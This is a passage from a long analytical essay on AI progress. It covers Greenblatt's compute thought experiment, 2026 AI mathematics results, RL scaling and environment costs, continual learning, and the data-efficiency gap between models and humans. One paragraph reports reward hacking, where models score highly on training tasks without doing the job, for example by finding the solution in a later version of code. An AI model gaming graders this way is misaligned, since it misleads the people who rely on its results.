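Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, took this idea to an extreme by imagining a training run of 10⁵⁰ operations, on chips that he acknowledged were physically impossible. The model would have well over 10²⁵ weights. It would learn to predict all the data people had ever produced and learn by RL to play every game ever made. The developers could then prompt it or train it further for particular tasks. Greenblatt gave this plan an 80% chance of producing AGI with the algorithms of 2023 and 50% with those of 2013.

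Sanders put the chance that such a system would work on the first try at 0.0%, to the nearest tenth of a percent. Even with more computing, he worried that it would not generalise to cases unlike those in training. A model of that size might memorise every file and win the games by exploiting bugs, without learning anything that applied elsewhere. To count as an AGI, it would have to learn skills that hardly appear in computer data but that people pick up quickly from their general understanding of the world. It would also have to plan, and to revise its own drafts, although its main training had taught it only to add the next token.

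Greenblatt answered that the plan resembled how OpenAI had trained GPT-4, which was already fairly general. He also doubted that the model would have to generalise very far, because existing data covers almost everything people do. And human intelligence seemed to him to have arisen in a similar way, from large brains learning to predict what they perceive and to achieve various goals.

Greenblatt's thought experiment involves far more computing than any real project. His training run is 10²⁰ times larger than the roughly 10³⁰ operations a person uses in the first 30 years of life, even by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's high estimate of the brain's computing. Someone can accept that so much computing would produce AGI and still think AGI is a century away. A forecast depends mainly on how much extra computing it takes to make up for a given weakness in the algorithms, which the thought experiment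 doesn't estimate.

Experience since 2023 is more informative. Developers have used a tiny fraction of 10⁵⁰ operations to build models that plan, check their own reasoning and revise their work over many hours. This counts against Sanders's near-certainty. But developers used reinforcement learning to teach the models to reason at length, so these abilities are not quite the unprompted generalisation he asked for.

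### The mathematical results of 2026

Open mathematical problems are a demanding test of this view, because nobody has published an answer for the model to memorise. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, which gave AI systems one week to solve ten research problems from the mathematicians' own unpublished work. None of the problems had appeared on the internet. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*, an internal OpenAI model probably solved at least five. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) adds that at least a couple of the ten had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them.

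AI solved harder problems within months. In May, OpenAI published an AI-generated counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. In August, according to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's Astra model solved ten problems that had each been open for at least a decade, and a computer checked every proof. In September, another unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

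On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. According to an AI-generated ranking, the 372 included 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. By then, 42% of the results had complete computer-checked proofs. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

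The model tried about 4,000 problems, made progress on roughly 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the model usually worked from a single prompt, which told it to produce a full solution even if the problem was known to be open.

The results were also cheap to produce. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert that to between $100 and $1,000. The average seems to leave out failed attempts. If each failure cost as much as a success, the cost per result would be about 11 times higher, or $1,000 to $11,000. That is still little compared with the salary of a mathematician who might work on such a problem for years.

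Some results cost much more. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing to attempt the Millennium Prize Problems, a group of famous questions that includes Navier-Stokes. Even so, as the amortisation argument predicts, the company trains one model at great expense and then applies it to thousands of problems, most of which cost little to try.

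The October results are evidence on whether the model did anything new or just recombined what it had read. Only 21% of them are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching through many cases. Most of the rest are general proofs. The most celebrated concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros whose position was in doubt lie within a vertical strip, and mathematicians had excluded them only from narrowing slivers at its edges. The model excluded them from an eighth of the strip's width on each side.

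The number theorist Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined such a strong partial result without a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which places all these zeros on the strip's centre line. The methods were less surprising. The proof uses a new sieve, a way of filtering numbers, but according to the manuscript its main contribution was to make two existing techniques work together.

In other results, the model found a way around an obstacle. One of the October papers is about whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. People had been stuck because they couldn't find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions, and the model found a proof that doesn't need such a definition. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that human researchers adapted the technique behind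 the unit distance result within a week to disprove another major conjecture. A method that experts take up so quickly is a real contribution, even if its parts were familiar.

These results show that a model trained on vast amounts of data can do more than reproduce it. The data did not contain the answers or, in some cases, the way to reach them. Much of human research also consists of combining known methods in new ways, so a model that does this well can be valuable without inventing a new field. The results do not show that a model can pose good questions, because OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. In October, Mowshowitz wrote that nobody could yet show that AI was better than people at making conjectures.

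The evidence is less informative about how well models learn a new subject from a few examples. Mathematics has an enormous written literature for pretraining, and computers can check many of its proofs, so developers can use RL to generate as much practice as they want. Each problem can also be stated precisely in a prompt. The office manager's knowledge of customers and suppliers has none of these advantages. A model can be excellent at solving new problems in a field it has trained on heavily and still be slow to learn an unfamiliar job.

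The problems the model failed to solve could help show how far its ability extends. When Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) appeared, OpenAI had not said which of the 4,000 problems these were. If the model did best in areas with the largest literatures, after allowing for difficulty, its success would seem to depend heavily on the amount of relevant training data. A similar success rate in areas with few published papers would be evidence that it can generalise from much less data.

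## The case that more training data cannot replace efficient learning

Most work lacks the vast literature and checkable answers that help AI in mathematics. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that models learn so inefficiently that they can master only the work their developers have prepared them for.

Patel sees little sign that models have become better at learning from a given amount of data. He attributes recent progress mainly to developers supplying more and better data on more subjects, and spending heavily on the computing needed to produce it.

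He sees RL as one way to produce such data, since the model's successful attempts become its training examples. Because RL needs some successes to start from, developers first pay people to show the model how to do the work in each field. For example, lawyers draft realistic securities filings, and management consultants write sample market research.

The model also needs far more practice than a person. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, whereas Patel says a model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, assumes 64 attempts per task in each of five training runs. The total of 320 is near the bottom of Patel's range.

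Patel concludes that AI will do well at common tasks, where this effort is worthwhile, and badly in jobs that keep producing unforeseen problems. He counts software engineering among those jobs, although many people expect AI to take it over first. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026, largely because AI will make them more useful.

That would be surprising if the AI Futures Project is right that AI can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. But Patel could win the bet for reasons unrelated to learning. Cheaper software might create so much demand that companies hire more engineers even while AI writes nearly all the code.

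Patel's argument depends on how strictly RL requires a model to succeed at a task sometimes before it can train on it. Early in 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that sell them training tasks. Several wanted a model to succeed at a task at least 2–3% of the time before training on it, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. The usual RL method compares attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all fail. But one interviewee suggested including some tasks that the model always fails, because they become learnable once it has trained on others. A series of tasks that gradually get harder can therefore teach a model to do things it could not do at the start, without a person demonstrating every step. Such a series is easiest to build in mathematics and code, so Patel's argument is weakest there.

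### What the speed of imitators shows

Patel finds further support in the progress of open models, whose weights anyone can download. He cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that they trail the best closed models by only four months. A follower can question a leading company's public model and train on the answers (distillation), but it cannot obtain the leader's internal training techniques that way. Patel reasons that followers would find it harder to catch up if those techniques were the main source of progress.

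The inference is weaker than it looks, because a model's answers reflect everything that made the model good, including its training techniques. A follower that trains on those answers gets some of the benefit of the techniques without learning what they were. Fast imitation therefore shows that others can copy a model's abilities cheaply, which is compatible with either source of progress.

The four-month figure may also make the followers look more capable than they are. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026), researcher JS Denain notes that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Some followers may also buy their data directly. According to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, the American data company Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants Chinese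 model developers as customers.

### The price of a new skill

Much of the data that AI companies now buy comes as RL environments. An environment is an imitation workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, where a model can practise. Each task has an instruction and a grader. In one example from Barber and Denain, the model uses a copy of a financial data terminal to find the five-year growth rates of several companies, and the grader checks its figures.

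A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000. Simple copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, which reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. More than 35 companies have formed to sell environments. In 2025, Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

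The companies that supply human experts have grown just as quickly. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that came from developers of general-purpose models. Contractors reportedly receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills (Outlook Business, *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*), which would be roughly $370 million to $430 million over those six months. Handshake, a former graduate job site, now has annualized revenue of nearly $1 billion from AI training, up from $550 million in January, The Information reports.

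These sums are still small compared with the cost of computing. Anthropic alone spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, though that figure includes the cost of running its models for customers.

At the usual prices, $1 billion buys roughly 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Brendan Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, so the money would pay for roughly 600 to 6,000 tasks per occupation. Mechanize estimates that training on a task uses about $2,400 of computing over its lifetime, which would add $1.2 billion to $12 billion to the cost. A large AI company could afford that over a few years, so cost alone is unlikely to keep AI from learning the common computer-based tasks of most occupations.

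Foody, who runs Mercor, adds that such general tasks leave out each company's own systems, policies and standards. Mercor has begun selling tests and training built around individual companies' workflows, so Foody has a financial interest in saying every employer needs them, but the earlier office manager example supports the claim.

Money also doesn't guarantee good tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the job, for instance by finding the solution in a later version of the same code. They also found it hard to produce more tasks without losing quality. Even a solution that passes without reward hacking may fall short of what an employer wants. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives the example of a well-known test of software repairs, where human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the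 repairs that automatic graders accepted.

### How much more computing RL would need

The essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", is much more skeptical of near-term AGI than Patel is. It puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. One of its reasons is that developers cannot physically increase RL computing by as much again as they already have, a claim based on figures from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford.

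Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale* (October 2025) starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show o1's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rising as computing increases a hundredfold. In one graph the computing is used for RL, and in the other it is used to think about each problem.

A hundredfold increase in inference computing raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The same increase in RL computing raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord treated this slope as half as steep, or 15 points for each tenfold increase. Gaining 60 points through RL would then take

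60 ÷ 15 = 4 tenfold increases, or 10⁴ = 10,000 times the computing.

Small differences in reading the graph change the answer substantially. If each tenfold increase adds 16.5 points, as a rise from 33% to 66% implies, the result is about 4,300. But a later OpenAI graph covering both o1 and its successor o3 showed a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which is closer to Ord's figure.

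He then compared RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates suggested that matching such a step through inference takes about 1,000 times more compute, or three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so it would take six, or a million times more compute.

| Increase in RL computing | Roughly equivalent to |
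|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 times more inference computing |
| 10,000 times | 100 times more inference computing |
| 1,000,000 times | 100 times more pretraining computing, or one GPT generation |

Scaling up RL had still been good value, because developers started with so little of it. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, using ten times more raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from the company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point by July 2025. Ord estimated that a further millionfold increase in RL would require a million data centres like the one that trained Grok 4, and five years of the world's electricity production.

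The "Frozen skills" essay repeats these costs but calls the benefit "modest" and says users might not notice it. Ord equates the benefit with a whole GPT generation, and users certainly noticed the change from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A November 2025 revision of his *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* also allows for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL before cheap growth ends. He still thought the result pointed to later AGI, and wrote in a summary of the piece that it "lengthens timelines".

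In a February 2026 reply for Epoch AI, Denain agreed that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer reasoning, but he thought the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure was thin. It rested on a few points from graphs without numbers on the computing axis, and outsiders did not know the details of the training. Ord partly addressed this in his revised version, which adds no data points but includes a copy of the o1 graphs with relative amounts of computing marked, confirming the hundredfold range.

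Denain also objected that RL had probably become more efficient. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL when it was a small part of the cost, and developers had probably improved their methods and training tasks since then. He cited experiments in which a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in computing as a common older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

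Those experiments come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to measure how scores rise during RL. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

gain in score = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B).

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain (A − R₀), and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, ten times C_mid yields about 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times yields about 99%, so any further compute can add only about 1% of it.

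Khatri and colleagues found that most design choices changed how quickly a model approached the ceiling, but a few also increased it. Doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger models also had higher ceilings. These results support Denain's case, because a better method can move the whole curve. They also support Patel's, because each curve applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. A developer near the ceiling needs new problems to make further progress if the model and method stay the same.

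None of these curves can support a forecast over a millionfold range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that fitted curves predicted results in mathematics reliably only up to about twice the computing already used, and did worse on coding and planning. The figure of five years of electricity is therefore one extrapolation that assumes unchanged chips and methods, not a physical limit. If better chips and methods together tripled the productivity of each dollar every year, they would provide a millionfold increase in about 13 years, or in six years if productivity grew tenfold every year.

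Ord also argues that RL takes so much compute because a model can learn very little from each token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Pretraining provides about three bits per token for most of the training run. In RL, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then find out only whether its answer was right, which is at most one bit. On tasks that take a million tokens, it can learn a hundred times less per token than that.

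Ord acknowledged that a grader that awards partial marks provides more information, and that knowing a piece of work succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a forum comment. But he suspected that RL would make models very good at the tasks they practised without improving them much at others. DeepMind's superhuman Go program, for example, could not play noughts and crosses. One start-up founder similarly told Barber and Denain that practice on mathematics transferred less well to other abilities. If Ord is right, developers will have to keep building skills one at a time, as Patel describes.

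### Work that leaves no record

Pretraining was relatively cheap because people had already written the text for other reasons. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. The largest training sets already contain tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens, so developers cannot count on another hundredfold increase from the same source.

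Models can generate almost any amount of new text. Using Mechanize's figures of 64 attempts per task and 500,000 tokens per attempt, one task produces 32 million tokens in each training run, and 100,000 tasks produce 3.2 trillion. Some companies also reuse the successful attempts as examples in other stages of training. But this method only produces data about work that someone can set as a task and grade.

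Much human work has never produced records suitable for training AI. The "Frozen skills" essay mentions psychotherapy, where privacy makes recordings so scarce that even human students have trouble seeing real sessions. Business and government negotiations happen in private, and hardly anyone films a factory worker using an obscure tool. If AI needs thousands of times more examples than a person, these gaps hinder it much more than a human trainee.

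Reed distinguishes more broadly between text that describes work and text that is the work. Code is the work itself, which helps explain why AI learned programming early. Most other writing about jobs is advice and commentary, and learning from it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Reed's example is the card game Dominion, which has plenty of strategy advice online. Training on that advice has taught Claude to write persuasively about strategy, but he does not think it would produce a player that wins.

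Reed goes further than Patel and thinks better sample efficiency would not solve this problem. Even a very quick learner can't learn from data that doesn't exist. Developers also can't simulate customers' reactions to a new product, because customers reveal their preferences only when someone offers it to them. He concludes that AI companies will have to deploy their models throughout the economy to get the data they need.

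This argument is persuasive about what AI can master before anyone uses it, but people lack the same data. Someone starting a first company has no records of investors' private reactions either, and learns from the first few meetings. An AI that learned as quickly could start out mediocre and improve on the job. Reed answers that developers could not perfect such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. However, they can test it on unfamiliar environments kept out of training, though nobody yet knows how well the results would predict its performance elsewhere.

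Robotics has an even smaller natural supply of data. Patel says that millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not taught robots to do complex, open-ended work, although a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. Operators' pay is not yet the main obstacle, since 10 million hours of demonstrations at $25 an hour would cost $250 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. Ten billion hours would cost $250 billion. No one knows which number of hours is closer to what general-purpose robots need.

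The essay adds that AI cannot learn from video in the way it learns from text, so the vast amount of footage online does not fill the gap. That would be a serious obstacle to transformative AGI, which has to do physical work, but it matters much less for a superhuman AI researcher, which works mostly with text and code. The essay also claimed in November 2025 that AI had never produced a correct and original idea, but the mathematical results of 2026 refuted this. Odds as extreme as 1 in 1,000 rested partly on that claim, which is a good reason to distrust them.

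### Learning on the job

Some skills go out of date even when plenty of data exists. DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on the equivalent of 60,000 years of the strategy game StarCraft II and reached the top league. Some leading players think its win rate then levelled off because the few people at that level played it repeatedly and learned how to beat it, while AlphaStar could not adapt in return. The essay "Frozen skills" predicts that a program like this would have the advantage in a best-of-five match, but that a human professional would win a series of 100 games played over a month.

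The missing ability is continual learning, which means improving through use and retaining what was learned. An AI office assistant with this ability would notice that a customer had rejected its last two reports, work out why, and write the next one differently. It would have to learn this from a handful of examples, often without a clear score, and without getting worse at anything else.

Current models cannot learn in their weights during use because companies freeze the weights before evaluation and release, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes. One practical reason is that training on new material can damage older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Millions of customers also share the same weights, so lessons from one company's files could leak to another, and keeping separate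 weights for every customer would cost more. And if the weights kept changing, the results of the company's safety tests would no longer apply to the model in use.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by putting new information in the prompt. Suppose a model can take a prompt of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. At Patel's figure of 2,000 words heard and read per hour, a full-time employee takes in 80,000 words a week, so the prompt could hold about nine weeks' worth. That might cover much of what a new office manager learns in the first few months. It would not cover several years, and the model may overlook details in a prompt that long.

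For longer periods, a model can keep notes in files and reread them later, or summarise its work when the prompt is nearly full and continue from the summary. *Prosaic Continual Learning* treats these as essentially the same technique, since in both cases the model writes compressed information for a later copy of itself. Newer models use their notes more successfully, and the essay predicts that the approach will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027.

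Notes work best for things that are easy to put into words, such as which supplier will rush an order. They help less with skills that come from practice, like sensing when a negotiation is about to fail, because a person who has handled 50 negotiations has usually learned more than they could write down. How much this limits AI depends on the job, and a model that already has most of the general skill from training may need little beyond the local facts.

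Other researchers are trying to make it practical for models to learn by updating their weights. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang*, recent work suggests that this may be closer than people commonly assume, which would shorten the path to AGI if the techniques work at scale. The best method so far seems to depend on the situation. Reinforcement learning during use adapts well when facts have changed, but unreliable scores easily mislead it. For some kinds of change, notes stored outside the model may be enough.

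People at Anthropic have been more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. As of December 2026, the weights of commercially available models still do not change with each customer's work, so his prediction can come true this year only if long prompts and better notes count as a satisfying solution.

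## How large the learning gap is and whether it is closing

Rare skills, unrecorded work and learning on the job are harder for AI because models need more data than people do. How much harder they are depends on the size of this learning gap. The most striking estimate, nearly a million to one, comes from a short calculation.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel supposes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has about 105,000 waking hours by the age of 18, which gives

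2,000 × 105,000 = 210 million words.

Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens. At three quarters of a word per token it would be 280 million, but the difference hardly matters here. He estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion is 100,000 times as many as 200 million, and 200 trillion is a million times as many.

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimated that the models receive about 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children do. His upper estimate for the speech around a child was a million words a month. At that rate, someone who also read two or three books a week might reach 400 million words by age 20. Someone who grew up with little conversation and no books might reach only 30 million.

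Frank and Patel roughly agree on how much data people learn from. Their ratios of model to human data differ mainly because Frank was writing about models like GPT-3, which trained on 500 billion tokens, and developers now use far more. The ratio has grown at least tenfold while models have improved at almost everything, so it is a poor measure of how well models learn.

The headline ratio also compares learners with very different skills. A leading model can answer some questions about law, medicine and chemistry in dozens of languages. A model might match an 18-year-old in many subjects after training on far fewer than 20 trillion tokens, but nobody knows how many it would need.

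There is still a large learning gap to explain. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human amounts of text could at best produce incoherent continuations, whereas a child who has heard very little speech can still learn a new board game at school. He also warned that children and models are hard to compare directly, because researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models hard ones.

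### Senses, evolution and earlier experience

Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. Patel estimates that, with sensory input included, a person receives the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. That would reduce the ratio to somewhere between 100 and 10,000.

The result depends heavily on the unit. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over an 18-year-old's 105,000 waking hours, that comes to nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A training set of 100 trillion tokens contains about 3 × 10¹⁴ bits, at Ord's figure of three bits per token. By this count, the 18-year-old has received more than ten times as much data as the model.

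However, people born blind miss almost all of those bits and still reach normal intelligence. Deaf people with early access to sign language do too, and Patel argues that they take in far fewer than 200 million words. The volume of sensory data therefore can't be what makes people learn quickly.

The kind of data may still matter. A blind child handles objects, moves around and gets answers to questions. Frank suggests that children may learn efficiently because they can connect words to experience, and because adults simplify their speech and respond to what the child says. A learner might get much more from words heard this way than from the same number of words from the internet. He supports this by noting that chatbots became more useful after reinforcement learning from human feedback. That is weak evidence, since the feedback mostly taught the models how to respond and may not have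 made them learn faster.

Another objection is that evolution has already pretrained the newborn brain, so it's unfair to compare it with a network that starts from random weights. But the genome is too small to hold a trained network. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, or two bits. The total is

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 0.75 gigabytes.

(Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a whole byte per base pair.) He guesses that a leading model has about 5 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up 5,000 gigabytes, more than 6,000 times the size of the genome, and only part of the genome concerns the brain.

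Evolution could, however, have stored a better way of learning, which might take up little space, just as the code that trains a language model is tiny compared with the finished weights. Patel thinks evolution probably found good settings and goals for learning, while the detailed connections form during life. Frank raises the possibility that infants start with basic expectations about objects, agents and events, and so need much less data. These ideas would explain the gap without reducing it. They also suggest that what language models lack is compact enough for researchers to find, though evolution had hundreds of millions of years to produce it.

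Evolution also poorly explains how much data models need after pretraining. Patel points out that an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

A better objection, at least for driving, is that learners have earlier experience to draw on, as a critic in the 2023 debate pointed out. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, but has already spent about 93,000 hours awake over 16 years, more than 4,000 times as long. Patel believes Waymo and Tesla have still needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than that, or roughly 100 million to a billion hours. Tesla's customers may have driven that much, but Waymo's driverless cars have covered only about 200 million miles. At 25 miles an hour, that is 8 million hours, less than 100 times the teenager's total, though Waymo also trains in simulation.

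Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 that people learn new games quickly partly because they draw on earlier experience. When the researchers hid the visual cues that help players recognise ladders, monsters and keys in a simple video game, the average time to finish rose from under two minutes to over 20.

If earlier experience fully explained why people learn to drive so quickly, a developer could train a model on years of general video and games and then teach it to drive in 20 hours. Nobody has done this. One possible reason is that a model able to learn that quickly would be too large for a car's computer.

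### How much data a larger model would save

Larger models learn more from the same data, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, 20 times the number of weights in Patel's hypothetical model. If a synapse is roughly comparable to a weight, AI might learn less efficiently than the brain simply because its networks are smaller.

The scaling law from the Chinchilla research makes it possible to estimate this effect. It predicts a model's loss L, a measure of its error in predicting text:

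L = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The N term is the extra error from having too few weights, and the D term is the extra error from having too little data. Researchers find A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to many training runs.

Since training computation grows roughly with N × D, a developer with a fixed amount of computing gets the lowest loss by choosing N and D so that a 1% increase in either would reduce the loss equally. This happens when

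a × A ÷ N^a = b × B ÷ D^b,

so the size term is b ÷ a times the data term. If N becomes infinite, the size term disappears. The data term can then grow by a factor of 1 + b ÷ a without making the total loss any worse. Because this term depends on D^b, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

(1 + b ÷ a)^(1 ÷ b).

With the original Chinchilla constants, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, an infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less data. Constants that Epoch AI researchers refitted in 2024 give about 7. A model 20 times larger, which would match the brain by the crude synapse count, would need only about 4.5 times less data. Patel rounds the figure for an infinite model to 10 and concludes that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether".

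The estimate assumes that the developer chose the model's size to minimise loss, which takes about 20 tokens per weight. Many developers instead train a smaller model on more data to make it cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models are trained on 2,000 tokens per weight. By the same formula, an infinitely large model could match one of these with about 200 times less data. So some of the apparent inefficiency comes from developers' decision to save on inference. The largest models are probably closer to 20 tokens per weight, since 100 trillion tokens for 5 trillion weights gives that ratio.

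The formula also assumes that the model sees each piece of text once and that the training method stays the same. It compares learners at equal loss, which is an odd standard for people, who are worse than language models at predicting the next word. The calculation shows that size alone is unlikely to close the gap, but better training methods still could.

### Training on limited data

*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) recounts that developers used to avoid repeating training data because repetition can make a model memorise the text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Rush, Barak and colleagues tested repetition in training runs of up to 900 billion tokens. They found that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as useful as new text, but further passes helped less.

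Models can benefit from more than four passes over the same data. Microsoft's Phi-4 improved with up to 12 passes over synthetic data. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that the number of useful passes increases with the amount of training per weight. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that repetition works better if the developer updates the weights after smaller batches of text and combines the documents into new sequences for each pass.

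Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become with unlimited computing but only 200 million tokens, which happens to be Patel's estimate for a human childhood. With ordinary settings, adding passes over the text or adding weights eventually made the results worse because the models overfitted, learning details of their training text that didn't help with new text.

To prevent this, the researchers increased weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, to about 30 times its usual strength in the largest models. Performance then kept improving with size. Their best single model matched what the ordinary method would achieve with 2.09 times as much data. They also trained five models separately and averaged their predictions, which helps because each model learns something slightly different from the same text. This ensemble matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much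 data.

Slowrun, a data-efficiency contest, allows even less text, 100 million tokens. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.8 billion weights under its rules. They repeatedly let a model settle into one solution, then pushed it towards another with large adjustments. They saved a copy after each cycle and trained each later copy partly to match the previous one's predictions. They then combined the copies' predictions, giving the most influence to copies that helped predict text kept out of training.

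| Experiment | Training text | Method | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | One model, strong weight decay | 2.09 times |
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | Five models | 3.75 times |
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | Infinitely many, infinitely large models (extrapolated) | 5.17 times |
| Slowrun baseline | 100 million tokens | Eight models, 32 passes each | About 10 times |
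| Mandal and colleagues | 100 million tokens | Combined copies, 960 passes in total | 12.9 times on prediction, 16 times on three tests |

These savings cannot be multiplied together or by the factor of 8.5 from the scaling law, because the experiments already use very large models for the amount of text. The contest results are also measured against a different baseline from the one Kim and colleagues used, so the savings aren't directly comparable.

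Kim and colleagues reported a larger saving in data, a factor of 17.5, when they trained an existing model further on mathematics. Eight models that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training on 73 billion tokens. Some of the gain came from fixing the original settings, since smaller batches alone raised the score at 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

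The methods save data by using more computing. Mandal and colleagues' largest run made 960 passes over its data and processed 96 billion tokens, about 75 times as many as the reference method would have needed to reach the same prediction error with new text. Combining models also raises inference costs because every model must process each prompt. Kim and colleagues avoided much of this increase by training one small model on text generated by an ensemble of eight. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

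Developers have a growing incentive to use more computing to make up for limited data. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold. They expect the data savings to persist with larger datasets, but they tested no more than 1.6 billion tokens, and leading models use over 10,000 times as many.

Taken at face value, a 16-fold saving would reduce a ratio of 100,000 to about 6,000. The gap is therefore narrowing in small experiments, but there is no public evidence of a similar improvement in leading models, whose training sets have continued to grow.

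Models trained on as much text as a child encounters also remain much less capable than a child. The largest system from Mandal and colleagues scored 49% on a set of easy school science questions. It scored 68% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would score 50%.

BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, has a track that limits training text to 10 million words, which a model may read up to ten times. By Frank's estimates, a child surrounded by conversation hears that many words in ten months, while one who hears little speech takes about eight years. An automated research system, described in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), produced the leading entry in September 2026. That entry and the other top models chose the more grammatical of two sentences 67–73% of the time. On a test of physical common sense, they scored between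 36 and 41, about the 37.5 expected from guessing. That test may be unfair to a model that has only read text, but the same models also struggled to keep track of objects when a passage described them being moved.

### Learning a new task after training

These experiments measure how much data it takes to train a capable model. Employers often care more about how quickly a trained model can learn something unfamiliar, which the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests try to measure.

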